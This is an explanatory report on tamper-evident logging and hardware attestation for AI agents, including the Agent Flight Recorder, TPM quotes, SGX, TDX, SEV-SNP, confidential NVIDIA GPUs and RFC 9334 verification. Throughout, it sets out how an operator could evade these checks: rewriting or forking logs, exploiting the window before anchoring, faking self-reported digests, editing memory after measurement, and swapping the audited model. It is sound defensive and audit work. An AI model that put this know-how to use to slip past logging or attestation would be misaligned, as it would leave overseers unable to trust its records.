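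Suppose an outside firm, acting as a witness, signed a statement after the third record of the original refund log, giving its length as 3 and its latest digest as 51fa. If the retailer later cuts off record 3, the log's length no longer matches the statement. If it rebuilds the log to change "allow, $900" to "deny, $900", the latest digest becomes 08b7, which doesn't match either. The retailer can't use its own keys to forge a new statement from the witness.

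According to Abak, a witness supports two claims: that the log was fresh when the witness signed, and that nobody has since shortened it relative to the signed statement. The witness doesn't confirm that any record is true, or that the log contains every refund, since it never observed the payment service. Nor can one witness rule out another version of the log signed by a different witness.

A witness's independence is harder to check than its signature. Abak requires the witness to have a different identity and key from the company, but adds that different keys prove little because one party can hold several. The verifier must explicitly accept the witness as independent. Even then, a dishonest witness could equivocate, meaning show different histories to different people, by signing one latest digest for the auditor and a conflicting one for the regulator. To catch this, the auditor and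 the regulator would have to compare what they received or consult several witnesses.

Schneier and Kelsey describe an informal version of witnessing in which untrusted machines regularly write one another's latest digests into their own logs. Anyone rewriting one machine's history then has to change the others' logs too. This would give more protection between a retailer and its suppliers than between two servers the retailer owns.

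Evolving keys try to keep old records credible after a signing key is stolen, whereas AIREP downgrades them unless there is independent evidence of when they were signed. Once a verifier treats the company's key as revoked, every record signed with it that lacks such evidence drops to the lowest of three assurance classes, even if it predates the theft. The company's own timestamps don't count, since a thief could write those as well. This rule is safer for the verifier, but it also downgrades an honest company's genuine records.

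Abak also warns that a digest doesn't necessarily hide what it represents. If a witness knows everything in a refund record except the amount, it can hash the record with each plausible amount until the result matches the digest. AIREP is experimental, comes from a single author, and has had no comprehensive independent security audit. Abak tested the software's correctness but not its speed.

### Merkle trees and public logs

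A transparency log replaces the private witness with a public record that anyone can inspect. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which lets the public audit the certificates that websites use to identify themselves. The company running such a log could still show different versions to different people, so users need auditors who compare versions and check that the log only grows.

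Transparency logs depend on the Merkle tree, which reduces many records to one digest while keeping each record separately checkable. The original digests of the three refund records are 7c1e, b204 and 51fa, again invented and shortened to four characters. A simple tree needs the number of entries to be a power of two, and when it isn't, one common fix is to repeat the last entry.

| Level | Digests |
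|---|---|
| Records | 7c1e, b204, 51fa, 51fa |
| Pairs | H(7c1e \|\| b204) = 3d90 and H(51fa \|\| 51fa) = c64b |
| Root | H(3d90 \|\| c64b) = 8f17 |

Suppose the retailer has published 8f17, and the customer who received $900 wants to show that record 2 is in the log. The retailer hands over record 2 and two other digests, 7c1e and c64b. The customer then

1. computes b204 from the record,
2. joins 7c1e and b204 and computes 3d90,
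3. joins 3d90 and c64b and computes 8f17, which matches the published root.

If the retailer had changed the record to "deny", the customer would get e93d in the first step and a different root at the end. This is an inclusion proof. It grows slowly, from seven extra digests for 100 records to twenty for a million. The customer sees only digests of other people's refunds. Repeating the last entry gives a log of three records the same root as a log that lists the third record twice, so each record needs a sequence number.

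An inclusion proof shows that a particular record is in the log, so it suits the customer, who cares about one record. It is less useful to the auditor, because it can't show that the log contains no other $900 refund.

### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* joins these techniques into one system for AI agents and anchors its log on a public blockchain, a ledger that many separate computers maintain and that no single company can easily rewrite. Its records are fuller than most. Each has eight parts:

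- the action the model proposed
- the rules checked and the verdict
- any human approval
- the command that actually ran
- its effects
- the documents and other inputs used
- digests of the software involved
- any agent that delegated the task

It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because reasoning traces vary between model versions and raise privacy concerns.

The recorder puts each event into a hash chain. After a fixed number of events, called an epoch, it builds a Merkle tree with root Mₜ and computes an epoch root:

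Rₜ = H(Mₜ || Rₜ₋₁)

The first epoch uses 32 zero bytes in place of an earlier root. Suppose the three refunds form one epoch, so that Mₜ = 8f17, and the previous epoch root was 20aa. The recorder publishes H(8f17 || 20aa) = 5be3. To finish the proof, the customer hashes 8f17 and 20aa together and compares the result with 5be3 on the blockchain. If the retailer later deletes the whole epoch, the next epoch will still link to 5be3, but no epoch left in the records will match it.

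The recorder stores the detailed contents of each event separately and can encrypt them, with a different key for each event. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can get only the keys for those three. This limit holds only while the audit is cooperative, because anyone who obtains the key for an epoch can read everything in it.

The tests used an artificial workload of up to 10,000 tool calls in eight categories, including file edits, database queries, approvals and delegations. About 15% of the calls ran at the same time as others. The timing tests ran on a single Apple computer, with 30 repetitions. Each row of the table adds one layer to the row above.

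| Configuration | Median time per event | Bytes per event | Edits and deletions detected | Forks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text log | 20.3 µs | 272 | 0% | 0% |
| Structured records | 6.0 µs | 476 | 0% | 0% |
| Hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 | 90% | 0% |
| Merkle tree | 48.8 µs | 512 | 100% | 0% |
| Blockchain anchor | 47.6 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% |

The paper says the full system adds about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, but its measurements give these as totals. The increase over the plain log is about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Either overhead is negligible compared with a call to a language model. Preparing the blockchain transaction at the end of each epoch takes about 30 milliseconds, but the system could do this in the background. On 38 events from real runs of a coding agent, the full system added about 14 microseconds per event.

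In each test, the experimenters tampered with a 10,000-event log at ten positions, and the hash chain missed only changes to the last event. There were no false alarms. But a determined operator would repair the broken links, as the retailer did with its three records, and rebuild the trees, so these detection figures need to be read with care.

The last column of the table therefore matters most when the operator is dishonest. In a fork, two versions of the log share a beginning and then diverge, and each is internally correct. A rebuilt log is a fork of the original. The verifier detected all ten forks with the blockchain anchor and none without it, because only the anchor gave it an outside digest to compare. This result follows almost directly from how digests work, so the test mainly confirms that the software makes the comparison correctly.

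The structured records also made searching easier. A text search of the plain log for one particular rule check returned 79 matches, only one of which was right. A search of the structured records returned only the right one. The failures were planted and the experimenters wrote the queries themselves, so a real investigation might show a smaller difference.

The cost depends heavily on the choice of blockchain. For 100,000 events in epochs of 100, the paper projects $6,885 on Ethereum's main network and $2.30 on a layer-2 network, which processes transactions in bulk and then records them on the main one. The projections are based on the computing effort of 100 transactions on a test network and on assumed prices, including $2,500 for one unit of Ethereum's currency. Both that price and the network fees fluctuate.

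The paper compares five options: no anchor, a signed digest, a transparency log, a timestamping authority (a service that signs a digest together with the time) and blockchain anchoring. It claims that only blockchain anchoring lets a stranger verify a record when the disputing parties have not agreed on an intermediary beforehand. This claim is a little too strong, because the verifier still relies on the retailer to announce which blockchain account belongs to its recorder. A retailer could anchor two histories from two accounts and, when a dispute arises, announce the one that suits it better. If two conflicting roots come from the same account, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct, but that rule helps only if the auditor has fixed the account in advance.

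A blockchain's advantage is that agreeing on an account number may still be easier than agreeing on a company to trust. The paper concedes that a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler for a retailer with a regular auditor. It compares the options only by argument, since its experiments didn't include a working log or timestamping authority.

### Between one anchor and the next

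Until the recorder publishes an epoch root, the operator can change any event in the epoch and recompute everything, a period the paper calls the compromise window. At one event per second, an epoch of 100 events leaves a window of 100 seconds. Cutting epochs to 10 events shortens the window to 10 seconds but raises the projected layer-2 cost to $22.95 per 100,000 events. Epochs of 1,000 events would cost $0.23 for the same number of events, with a window of about 17 minutes.

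When an agent produces fewer records, there is more time to alter them before they are anchored. If the refund agent produces one record a minute, it takes 100 minutes to fill an epoch of 100 records. The retailer could pay $900 at 14:31, notice the mistake at 14:40 and change the record well before the epoch is anchored to the blockchain. Anchoring at fixed time intervals would avoid this. At the paper's assumed prices, one anchor a minute on a layer-2 network costs about $3.30 a day, however few refunds there are.

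A fixed schedule also makes delays visible. An operator can hold back an anchor while it decides what to put in the record, and then blame a network fault. The agent keeps working during such a fault, so the window grows until the connection returns. *Agent Flight Recorder* suggests that someone outside should monitor how regularly anchors appear. Evolving keys can also protect part of the window, since an intruder who breaks in between two anchors can't forge tags for records already written. They don't help against an operator who has kept the old keys.

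An anchor also can't restore lost records. If the retailer loses its records, or says it has, the 32 bytes on the blockchain still show that a log existed. To see the contents, a regulator would need its own copy. Otherwise, it would need a rule that treats missing records as a violation.

Anchoring the log, however often, doesn't make it complete, and *Agent Flight Recorder* doesn't claim that it does. The links between epochs reveal a missing epoch, but if the recorder never received the record of the $900 payment, or dropped it before sealing the epoch, the remaining records still form a valid tree.

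### What needs no special hardware

Of the four questions to ask of any proof, these methods are most useful for the one about alteration. Once someone the retailer doesn't control holds a digest, the retailer can't change the records it covers without detection, even if the retailer owns the server, the keys and every copy of the log. Evolving keys alone give a weaker guarantee, which covers changes made by an intruder who breaks in after the records were written.

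A witness or an anchor exposes the deletion of records that existed when it took the digest, but it can't detect refunds that bypassed the recorder. Finding those still requires comparing the log with an independent list of payments.

Anchoring doesn't make a record true, since a blockchain preserves a false denial as well as a true one. Independent observers can help establish what happened, and they need no special hardware either. AIREP uses separate records for the decision, the instruction, the execution and the observed effect, and it distinguishes effects reported by the executor from those reported by an independent party. A signed statement from the payment provider that no $900 left the account would support the denial far better than another signature from the retailer.

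These methods provide almost no evidence that the supposed software produced the record. *Agent Flight Recorder* includes a field for digests of the agent's software, but the recorder fills it in, so a modified recorder can enter false digests. The digests McCann suggests have the same weakness. *Agent Flight Recorder* proposes, as future work, running the gateway that handles the agent's tool calls in a TEE, so that an outsider could compare the hardware's measurement of the gateway with a published build.

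## How hardware measures a machine and signs the result

An auditor can't verify which policy engine the retailer is running just by asking the server. The genuine engine would read its own file, compute the digest (say, 41aa) and send it back, but a modified engine that pays every refund could send the same digest, because its author can write "41aa" into the code. Having a second program do the measuring doesn't help much, because the administrator can replace that program too. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, writes of such self-reports that "the witness is also the suspect". An operator could swap an audited AI model for another one, or disable a safety filter, and the machine's signed records would look just as valid.

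The auditor could send a nonce and ask for the digest of the program joined to it, so that nobody can write the answer into the code in advance. But the retailer can keep a copy of the original program on the server and have the modified program hash that copy with the nonce.

### Timing the answer

Software-based attestation tries to detect changes to memory by timing how long it takes to read. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) describes two such schemes, SWATT and Pioneer. Each adds a loop to the program. The loop reads memory in a pseudo-random order and computes a checksum while the verifier times it. An attacker who has changed part of the memory has to redirect some of the reads to a hidden copy of the original contents, which takes a little extra time.

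*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to the NVIDIA A100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) with no hardware support for trusted execution. Most large AI models run on GPUs. A verifier on the same machine sends the GPU fresh challenges, and a program on the GPU must return the right checksum of its own code within a time limit. The program occupies as many of the GPU's processors and registers as it can, so an attacker's extra instructions have to use slower memory, which takes about 30 clock cycles to reach instead of 4.

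All of this works only if the attacker cannot compute the checksum faster than the verifier expects. Ivanov and colleagues assume that the verifier knows the GPU's exact model, memory layout and clock speed, and that the checksum runs on the fastest GPU in the machine. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, lists similar assumptions for the whole approach: the device gets no help from other devices, and nobody can speed up the code or split the work. These assumptions are hard to accept when the adversary is the operator, who could connect a faster machine.

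According to *ASSURED* (2018), the method is also unsuitable over the internet because the timing is consistent enough only when the verifier is one network hop away. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* also objects that these schemes are largely heuristic, with no formal lower bound on how much extra work an attacker can hide, and that a local attacker can replay old answers or reorder the computation. SAGE's fresh challenges and order-sensitive checksum deal with replay and reordering, but the verifier must still assume that no faster version of the code exists. SAGE needs no special hardware in the GPU, but it runs its verifier inside Intel SGX, a hardware-protected area of the CPU.

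### Measured boot

In measured boot, the running program measures the next one before starting it. The measurements go into a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which is either a separate small chip or a protected part of another chip.

The TPM keeps measurements in platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software can't write a value of its choice into the registers that cover start-up. It can only extend them, which means that the TPM joins the new measurement to the current value and stores the digest of the two:

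PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)

The retailer's log used the same arithmetic for its hash chain. The retailer could overwrite every digest in its log file, however, whereas no software command can set one of these registers back to an earlier value. A register returns to its starting value only when the machine restarts, and then the measurements begin again:

1. The first piece of firmware measures the rest of the firmware, extends a register with the result, and runs it.
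2. The firmware does the same for the boot loader, the small program that loads the operating system.
3. The boot loader does the same for the kernel, the core of the operating system.
4. The kernel can go on to measure programs and files before it opens them. Linux has a facility for this, the Integrity Measurement Architecture.

Nothing measures the first piece of firmware, so it belongs to the root of trust along with the TPM.

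Suppose one register covers two components. The server should load the rules file with the $500 limit (digest 9c02) and then the policy engine (digest 41aa). The digests are again invented and shortened to four characters. The register starts at 0000.

| What the server loads | After the first component | After the second component |
|---|---|---|
| $500 rules, then policy engine | H(0000 \|\| 9c02) = f514 | H(f514 \|\| 41aa) = 70bd |
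| $5,000 rules, then policy engine | H(0000 \|\| d7e5) = 3a86 | H(3a86 \|\| 41aa) = c15e |
| Policy engine, then $500 rules | H(0000 \|\| 41aa) = 6b1f | H(6b1f \|\| 9c02) = a380 |

The second row differs from the first only in the content of the rules file, and the final value changes from 70bd to c15e. The third row has the right components in the wrong order and ends at a380. The order can matter because a policy engine that allows everything until it has rules, as Microsoft's does, could approve any refund request that arrived before the rules were loaded.

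If the retailer replaces the policy engine, the kernel measures the replacement before running it, and the register no longer ends at 70bd. The replacement can still send "41aa" to anyone who asks, but it can't return the register to 70bd. That would require a measurement m for which H(current value || m) = 70bd, and with full-length digests nobody knows a feasible way to find one.

Each stage has to measure the next one correctly. A modified kernel could record 41aa for any program, but the boot loader has already measured that kernel, so the mismatch appears one step earlier. An approved kernel with a security flaw is a harder problem, because an attacker can take it over after start-up and run other software while the register still holds the approved value.

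Measured boot lets the retailer start any software and stores a measurement of that software in the TPM. It is easy to confuse with secure boot, in which each stage checks a signature on the next and blocks it if the check fails.

### The quote and the key behind it

The auditor can't see the registers directly, and software on the server could misreport them. So the TPM signs them:

1. The verifier sends a nonce.
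2. Software on the server passes the nonce to the TPM and asks for a quote over certain registers.
3. The TPM signs a statement that covers the register values and the nonce, using an attestation key that never leaves it in usable form.
4. The server sends the quote to the verifier, usually with a list of the individual measurements.

Even if the software that carries these messages is hostile, it can't alter the values without invalidating the signature, though it can withhold the quote. The verifier then compares the values with the reference values for approved software.

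Sokolov tested this on a register that held a stand-in measurement for an AI model. The quote passed with the expected measurement and a fresh nonce. When Sokolov changed the measurement, the signature was still valid but the register no longer matched the expected value. An old quote sent in reply to a new nonce failed the freshness check.

Sokolov states that the TPM in this experiment was a software emulator, so the results show only that the protocol works. A retailer could also use an emulator, load any register values it liked, and sign them with a key from an ordinary file. The resulting quote would have a valid signature, so the verifier needs evidence that the signing key belongs to a real TPM.

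Certificates from the manufacturer supply that evidence. The manufacturer gives each TPM a secret identity key and signs a certificate for the matching public key. A separate attestation key normally signs the quotes, so an enrolment step has to establish that both keys are in the same TPM. A verifier can then follow a chain from the quote to the attestation key, then to the TPM's identity key, and finally to the manufacturer's root certificate, which the verifier obtained in advance. An emulator has no identity key certified by the manufacturer.

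Sokolov points out that hardware attestation moves the question of trust without removing it, since the auditor now depends on the manufacturer's certificates.

### Why a TPM is not enough against the administrator

A TPM reports what software the machine loaded but doesn't protect that software afterwards. The retailer's administrator could start the approved policy engine, wait until the kernel has measured it, and then use a debugging tool to change the $500 limit in memory. The kernel doesn't measure the engine again, so the register still holds 70bd and the next quote passes.

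A TEE combines reporting with isolation. The processor measures what goes into the protected area and then keeps other software out, including the administrator's debugging tool. The main designs differ in how much they put inside:

| | TPM | Intel SGX | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | nothing beyond its own keys and registers | part of one program | a whole virtual machine | a whole virtual machine |
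| What the measurements cover | boot software, and later files if the kernel measures them | the enclave's initial code and data | the virtual machine's initial contents, and later stages if its software measures them | the virtual machine's initial contents |
| Memory encryption | none | the enclave's memory | the virtual machine's private memory | the virtual machine's private memory |
| Who signs the quote | the TPM | Intel's quoting enclave | Intel's quoting enclave | a security processor on the AMD chip |
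| Software the verifier must still trust | the operating system and anything with administrator rights | the code in the enclave and Intel's supporting enclaves | the operating system in the virtual machine, Intel's TDX module and quoting enclave | the operating system in the virtual machine and AMD's firmware |

### Process enclaves: Intel SGX

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) divide a program into an ordinary part and a protected part, called an enclave. As the processor sets up the enclave, it computes a digest of the code and data it loads and their positions in the enclave. The operating system can start or stop the enclave but can't read its contents, because the processor encrypts the enclave's memory.

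To get a quote, the enclave requests a report from the processor, which includes the enclave's measurement and a short piece of data the enclave supplies, such as a nonce. The processor protects the report with an authentication code that other enclaves on the same machine can check. Intel's quoting enclave checks this code and signs the quote with a key that leads back to an Intel certificate.

SGX's main attraction is that the verifier doesn't have to trust the machine's main operating system with the enclave's secrets. The drawback is that programs usually rely on an operating system. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, used Gramine, a small substitute that runs inside the enclave and handles a program's requests for files and other services. Each Gramine enclave has a manifest that names the program to run and the files it may trust, with a digest of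 each file. The processor measures the manifest too, so if the retailer listed the rules file there, the enclave's measurement would also depend on the $500 limit.

The processor doesn't measure anything outside the enclave, so a recorder inside one can still receive false facts from an ordinary program.

Chrapek and colleagues also measured the overhead of SGX, in work that Intel supported with hardware and funding. They ran Llama2, a family of language models from Meta, entirely on Intel CPUs. On one processor, SGX added between 4.8% and 6.2% overhead compared with running directly on the machine. On two processors the overhead reached 230%, mainly because SGX treats the memory of both processors as a single pool and may put all the data in the memory attached to one of them.

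### Confidential virtual machines: Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP

A virtual machine is a simulated computer that has its own operating system and shares physical hardware with other virtual machines. A program called the hypervisor manages them and can normally read all their memory. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP turn a virtual machine into a TEE, called a confidential virtual machine, that the hypervisor can't read or change. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that each confidential virtual machine gets its own temporary key, and that an encryption engine in the processor's memory controller encrypts data on the way to memory and decrypts it on the way back.

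With TDX, the hypervisor is outside the protected area, and an Intel program called the TDX module stands between it and the virtual machine. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how a quote is produced. Software in the virtual machine gets a report from the TDX module and passes it to the quoting enclave, which is on the same host but outside the virtual machine. The quoting enclave signs the report with an attestation key that an Intel-certified key has signed. The virtual machine then sends the quote to the verifier. The quoting enclave is an SGX enclave, so a TDX quote also depends on SGX being sound.

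TDX measures the virtual machine's initial contents, mostly its firmware. It also provides registers that software in the virtual machine can extend, with the same arithmetic as a PCR, as it loads the kernel and later programs. SEV-SNP's report covers the initial contents but has no such registers. People who build SEV-SNP machines therefore either include digests of the kernel and later stages in the initial contents, or add a virtual TPM inside the protected area. A security processor on the AMD chip signs the report with a key specific to that chip, and AMD certifies the key.

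Confidential virtual machines are much easier to use than enclaves because they run ordinary operating systems and unmodified programs. But this means the verifier has to trust a whole operating system and its services, any of which might have a flaw. In single-processor tests by Chrapek and colleagues, TDX added 5.5% to 10.7% overhead compared with running directly on the machine, and 3.0% to 7.0% compared with an ordinary virtual machine.

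The verifier also needs to know who can log in to the confidential virtual machine. Cloud customers usually buy these machines for protection from the cloud provider, and the customer's own staff remain administrators inside them. Here the customer is the retailer. If the retailer's administrator can log in and edit the policy engine's memory, the encryption doesn't help the auditor.

Schambach and colleagues found the same gap in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines. One standard command gives a Kubernetes administrator a command line with full rights inside a confidential virtual machine. In their design, a module in the virtual machine's kernel measures each AI application as it runs and disables the functions for copying out its memory. A separate service, also running in a TEE, releases decryption keys only to applications that match a policy. The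 hardware's start-up measurement includes the module, so a verifier can tell whether it was present.

For the refund agent, a simpler approach would be to build a virtual machine with no way to log in or load unapproved programs. Someone other than the retailer would have to confirm this by inspecting it. The measurement then lets the auditor check that the server started that machine and not a similar one with a login.

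### Extending attestation to an NVIDIA GPU

The CPU's protection ends where data leaves for another device, and large AI models need a GPU. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the protected area to the GPU. Much of the design is secret, so Gu and colleagues reconstructed it by modifying NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepting messages to an H100 GPU, and comparing the results with patents. They describe roughly the following sequence:

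1. The GPU starts from fixed code in the chip and loads only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
2. It combines a secret, fused into the chip at manufacture, with measurements of certain firmware to derive an attestation key. Different firmware therefore leads to a different key.
3. NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the confidential virtual machine, agrees a shared secret with the GPU. The two sides derive separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic.
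4. The GPU blocks the host's access to a protected region of its memory and to most of its control registers.
5. A verifier inside the virtual machine sends a nonce, and the GPU returns a signed report with 64 measurement records, covering things such as firmware and configuration.

A chain of five certificates connects the attestation key to NVIDIA. The GPU supplies the certificates for the attestation key and the device's identity, and the driver supplies the other three. The verifier replaces the driver's copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, the last in the chain, with its own because a compromised driver could supply a false one.

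Once the GPU is ready, the virtual machine encrypts data, places it in an unprotected area of memory, and lets the GPU collect and decrypt it. Results come back the same way. The host can see the encrypted data but can't read it.

Gu and colleagues tested the blocking by reading the H100's whole 16 MB space of control registers. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 locations returned other values. NVIDIA hasn't published what most of the registers do, so outsiders can't easily judge whether those values matter.

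In an H100, data is also unencrypted once it reaches the GPU's own memory. That memory is in the same package as the processor, and the design relies on the package being very hard to open and probe without destroying it. Chrapek and colleagues consider this protection weaker than that of a CPU TEE, which encrypts its memory.

In this design, the GPU's report is of little use without a quote for the confidential virtual machine:

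- The virtual machine holds the prompts, the AI model and the program code before it sends them to the GPU.
- It contains the driver that controls the GPU and holds the keys for the encrypted traffic.
- The program that checks the GPU's report normally runs there too.

Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of the virtual machine undermines the GPU's protection.

The virtual machine is also the natural place to check which AI model is running. If the retailer replaces the audited model with a cheaper one, the GPU's report doesn't change, because the GPU is still genuine and its firmware still has NVIDIA's signature. The replacement would show only if software in the virtual machine measured the model file before loading it and added the result to the attested state. Sokolov notes that not all deployments do this.

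### Which hardware supports it

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing in its Hopper GPUs (including the H100 and H200) and kept it in Blackwell (including the B200). Older GPUs such as the A100 don't have it. To use it, the Hopper and Blackwell systems described here also need a CPU that supports TDX or SEV-SNP.

Models too large for one GPU need several, which exchange data over a fast link called NVLink. Hopper GPUs don't encrypt that link. NVIDIA offers a separate protected mode for certain Hopper systems, including eight-GPU H100 machines, while the B200 can encrypt NVLink traffic. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the Rubin architecture has the third generation of NVIDIA's confidential computing. The same page advertises "Confidential Bare Metal", so some later systems may not need a confidential virtual machine.

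### What confidential GPU mode costs

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* claims 98% of normal performance. Independent measurements show losses ranging from about 2% to nearly 40%. All of them concern inference (running a finished model), not training.

In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested one H100 on Google Cloud. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), of the company Confidential.ai, tested up to eight B200s in one machine with TDX. Chrapek and colleagues rented an H100 with an AMD processor from Microsoft Azure, and Schambach and colleagues used an H200 with TDX.

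The table gives the share of normal throughput that each test lost in confidential mode. Throughput is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, that the system produces per second.

| Test | GPUs | Model and workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | 1 H100 | Llama2 7B, various batch and input sizes | 4.4–7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15.0% |
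| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues | 1 H200 | Llama 3.1 8B, 128 tokens in and out, batches of 1 to 64 | about 39% falling to 26% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software, 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out, 32 requests at once | 1.5% |
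| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | the same | 2.8–3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | the same, but 256 tokens out | 14.4% |

Some of these figures differ from the published ones because the studies calculate overhead differently. Wang and colleagues report gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide by the slower, confidential speed. Schambach and colleagues report overheads of 62.8% for single requests and 35.0% for batches of 64. They also report that the time between tokens rose by 73.9% and 35.2%, which is consistent with those overheads only if they too divided by the confidential speed. The table's figures of 39% and 26% assume that they did.

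Asad and Grunseid offer the best explanation for the wide range. The GPU calculates almost as fast in confidential mode, and the slowdown comes from its communication with the CPU. Each time the CPU submits work to the GPU, sending the command through an encrypted channel adds about 12 microseconds. The model Qwen3.5-9B took 4.51 ms per step in normal mode and 6.79 ms in confidential mode, a difference equal to the added delay from about 185 submissions. Software that bundles many submissions into one avoids most of this delay, and larger batches spread it over more requests.

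Standard software also loses time in confidential mode because the GPU has to wait while the software copies each finished token back to the CPU. In normal mode, the GPU works on the next token during the copy. This wait accounts for most of the 34–39% loss with Qwen3-8B. A software patch moves the copying to a separate worker. In the single-GPU tests, it cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 ms, about the same as in normal mode. With the patch, a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, lost less than 1% as the number of simultaneous requests varied, but it still lost 6.5% with one combination of long input and output.

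Software can't remove the overhead of encrypting traffic between GPUs. This traffic is heaviest while the model reads its input, so the overhead per token is lower when the answer is long. A refund agent that reads a long complaint and replies with a short instruction to the payment service is closer to the 14.4% case than to the 3% case.

Wang and colleagues also found that a confidential system can reach its limit sooner. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, throughput stopped rising at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode and about 40 in normal mode. They also report that users waited 22% to 28% longer for the first token, but this figure is less informative because most of the wait was probably queueing. Requests arrived at ten per second, and in a separate test the same setup completed only about 1.5 Mistral requests per second in normal mode. All the tests ran with Secure Boot off, so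 the figures don't measure the speed of a fully secured system.

Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long it takes to perform attestation or start a confidential virtual machine. These delays occur mainly when a machine starts or a verifier requests a quote, so they matter more for short-lived machines than for those that run for weeks.

The retailer may not need a confidential GPU. The policy engine that enforces the $500 limit is an ordinary program on the CPU, and it treats the AI model's output as only a proposal. The retailer could show that the right policy engine and rules were in place by running them and the recorder in a CPU TEE, with the model outside. It would need to bring the GPU into the protected area if the rules also required a particular model to handle complaints, or if customers' messages had to stay hidden from the company that owns the hardware.

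## How a quote is checked and what a pass does not establish

When the retailer's server sends a quote, someone has to decide whether its measurements are acceptable. RFC 9334, the IETF's general description of remote attestation, defines seven roles for this work. Sokolov applies the RFC's approach to AI agents, and for the refund agent the four roles that matter most look like this:

- The attester produces evidence about its own state. Here the attester is the retailer's server, and the evidence is the quote.
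- The endorser vouches for the attester's hardware and keys. Usually this is the chip's manufacturer.
- The verifier checks the evidence against the endorser's statements and the reference values, and issues a result.
- The relying party acts on the result. It could be the auditor, or a payment provider that accepts requests only from approved software.

The other three roles are supplying the reference values, setting the rules the verifier applies, and setting the rules the relying party applies. One company can fill several roles, and how much the result is worth depends heavily on which ones the retailer fills.

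### One check, step by step

Suppose the auditor's verifier checks the server from the measured-boot example, where the $500 rules and the genuine policy engine leave the register at 70bd.

1. The verifier follows the certificates from the key that signed the quote to the manufacturer's root certificate. If the chain breaks, the key could belong to an emulator.
2. It checks that the manufacturer hasn't revoked any of these certificates and that the chip's firmware is recent enough. Old firmware may have known flaws that let an attacker read protected memory or steal keys.
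3. It compares the nonce in the quote with the one it sent.
4. It compares the measurements with its reference values. With the $5,000 rules the register would hold c15e, and the check would fail even though the signature is genuine.
5. It sends the relying party a result.

Firmware status is easy to get wrong because compromised firmware can misreport its version. Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features on WhatsApp messages inside TEEs, avoids this by taking the version from an AMD-signed certificate. The WhatsApp app then rejects any version below a minimum set in its source code, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026).

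The same audit shows why the nonce matters. Before the review, the system's attestation reports contained neither a timestamp nor a random value from the client, so an attacker who had broken into one TEE once could have saved its report and connection keys and reused them indefinitely. Under RFC 9334, an attester can also show freshness with timestamps from synchronised clocks or with epoch identifiers, values that change periodically and show roughly when the attester made the evidence.

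The Entity Attestation Token, defined in RFC 9711, is a standard format for carrying evidence and results. Veraison is an open-source verifier that takes evidence, endorsements and reference values and produces results. An IETF draft proposes four levels for a result: affirming, warning, contraindicated and none. "None" means the verifier has reached no conclusion, so a relying party shouldn't treat it as a pass.

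### Keeping the reference values current

Suppose the retailer fixes a bug in the policy engine, which changes the engine's digest from 41aa to 5d3e. The register now ends at H(f514 || 5d3e) = 92ac (these digests are invented too), and a verifier that knows only 70bd will reject a server running the fixed engine. The verifier needs the new value before the update begins and must accept both values while the retailer updates its servers. Afterwards, someone has to remove 70bd from the accepted values, or the retailer could go back to the version with the bug and still pass.

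If each reference value covers the whole register, the verifier needs one for every combination of components, so 4 firmware versions, 3 kernels and 5 policy engines require 60 values. The server can instead send its list of individual measurements with the quote. The verifier recomputes the register from the list, confirms that it matches the quote, and looks up each digest separately. This takes only 12 reference values, but the verifier also needs rules about which combinations and loading orders to accept.

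RFC 9334 covers little of this, because the subject was outside the working group's scope at the time. A later draft in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* gives more detail. Unmitigated Risk says that attestation infrastructure "does not work at scale". This claim is most convincing for large fleets of varied machines. A retailer that runs its policy engine in one fixed virtual machine would have far fewer values to maintain.

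A wrong reference value can do more harm than a missing one, because the verifier may pass software that nobody approved. Edgeless Systems makes Contrast, which runs programs in confidential virtual machines and generates the policies for checking them. In August 2026, it published a critical advisory stating that these policies didn't detect every substituted program image. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft by individual researchers, lists the advisory.

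Even with a correct and current reference value, an outside auditor can see only that the server loaded 41aa, not what that program does. If the build is reproducible, anyone who compiles the same source code in the same way gets the same file and therefore the same digest. The auditor can then connect 41aa to source code that people can read. If the code is secret, the auditor has to rely on a reviewer who has seen it, built it and signed a statement of the digest.

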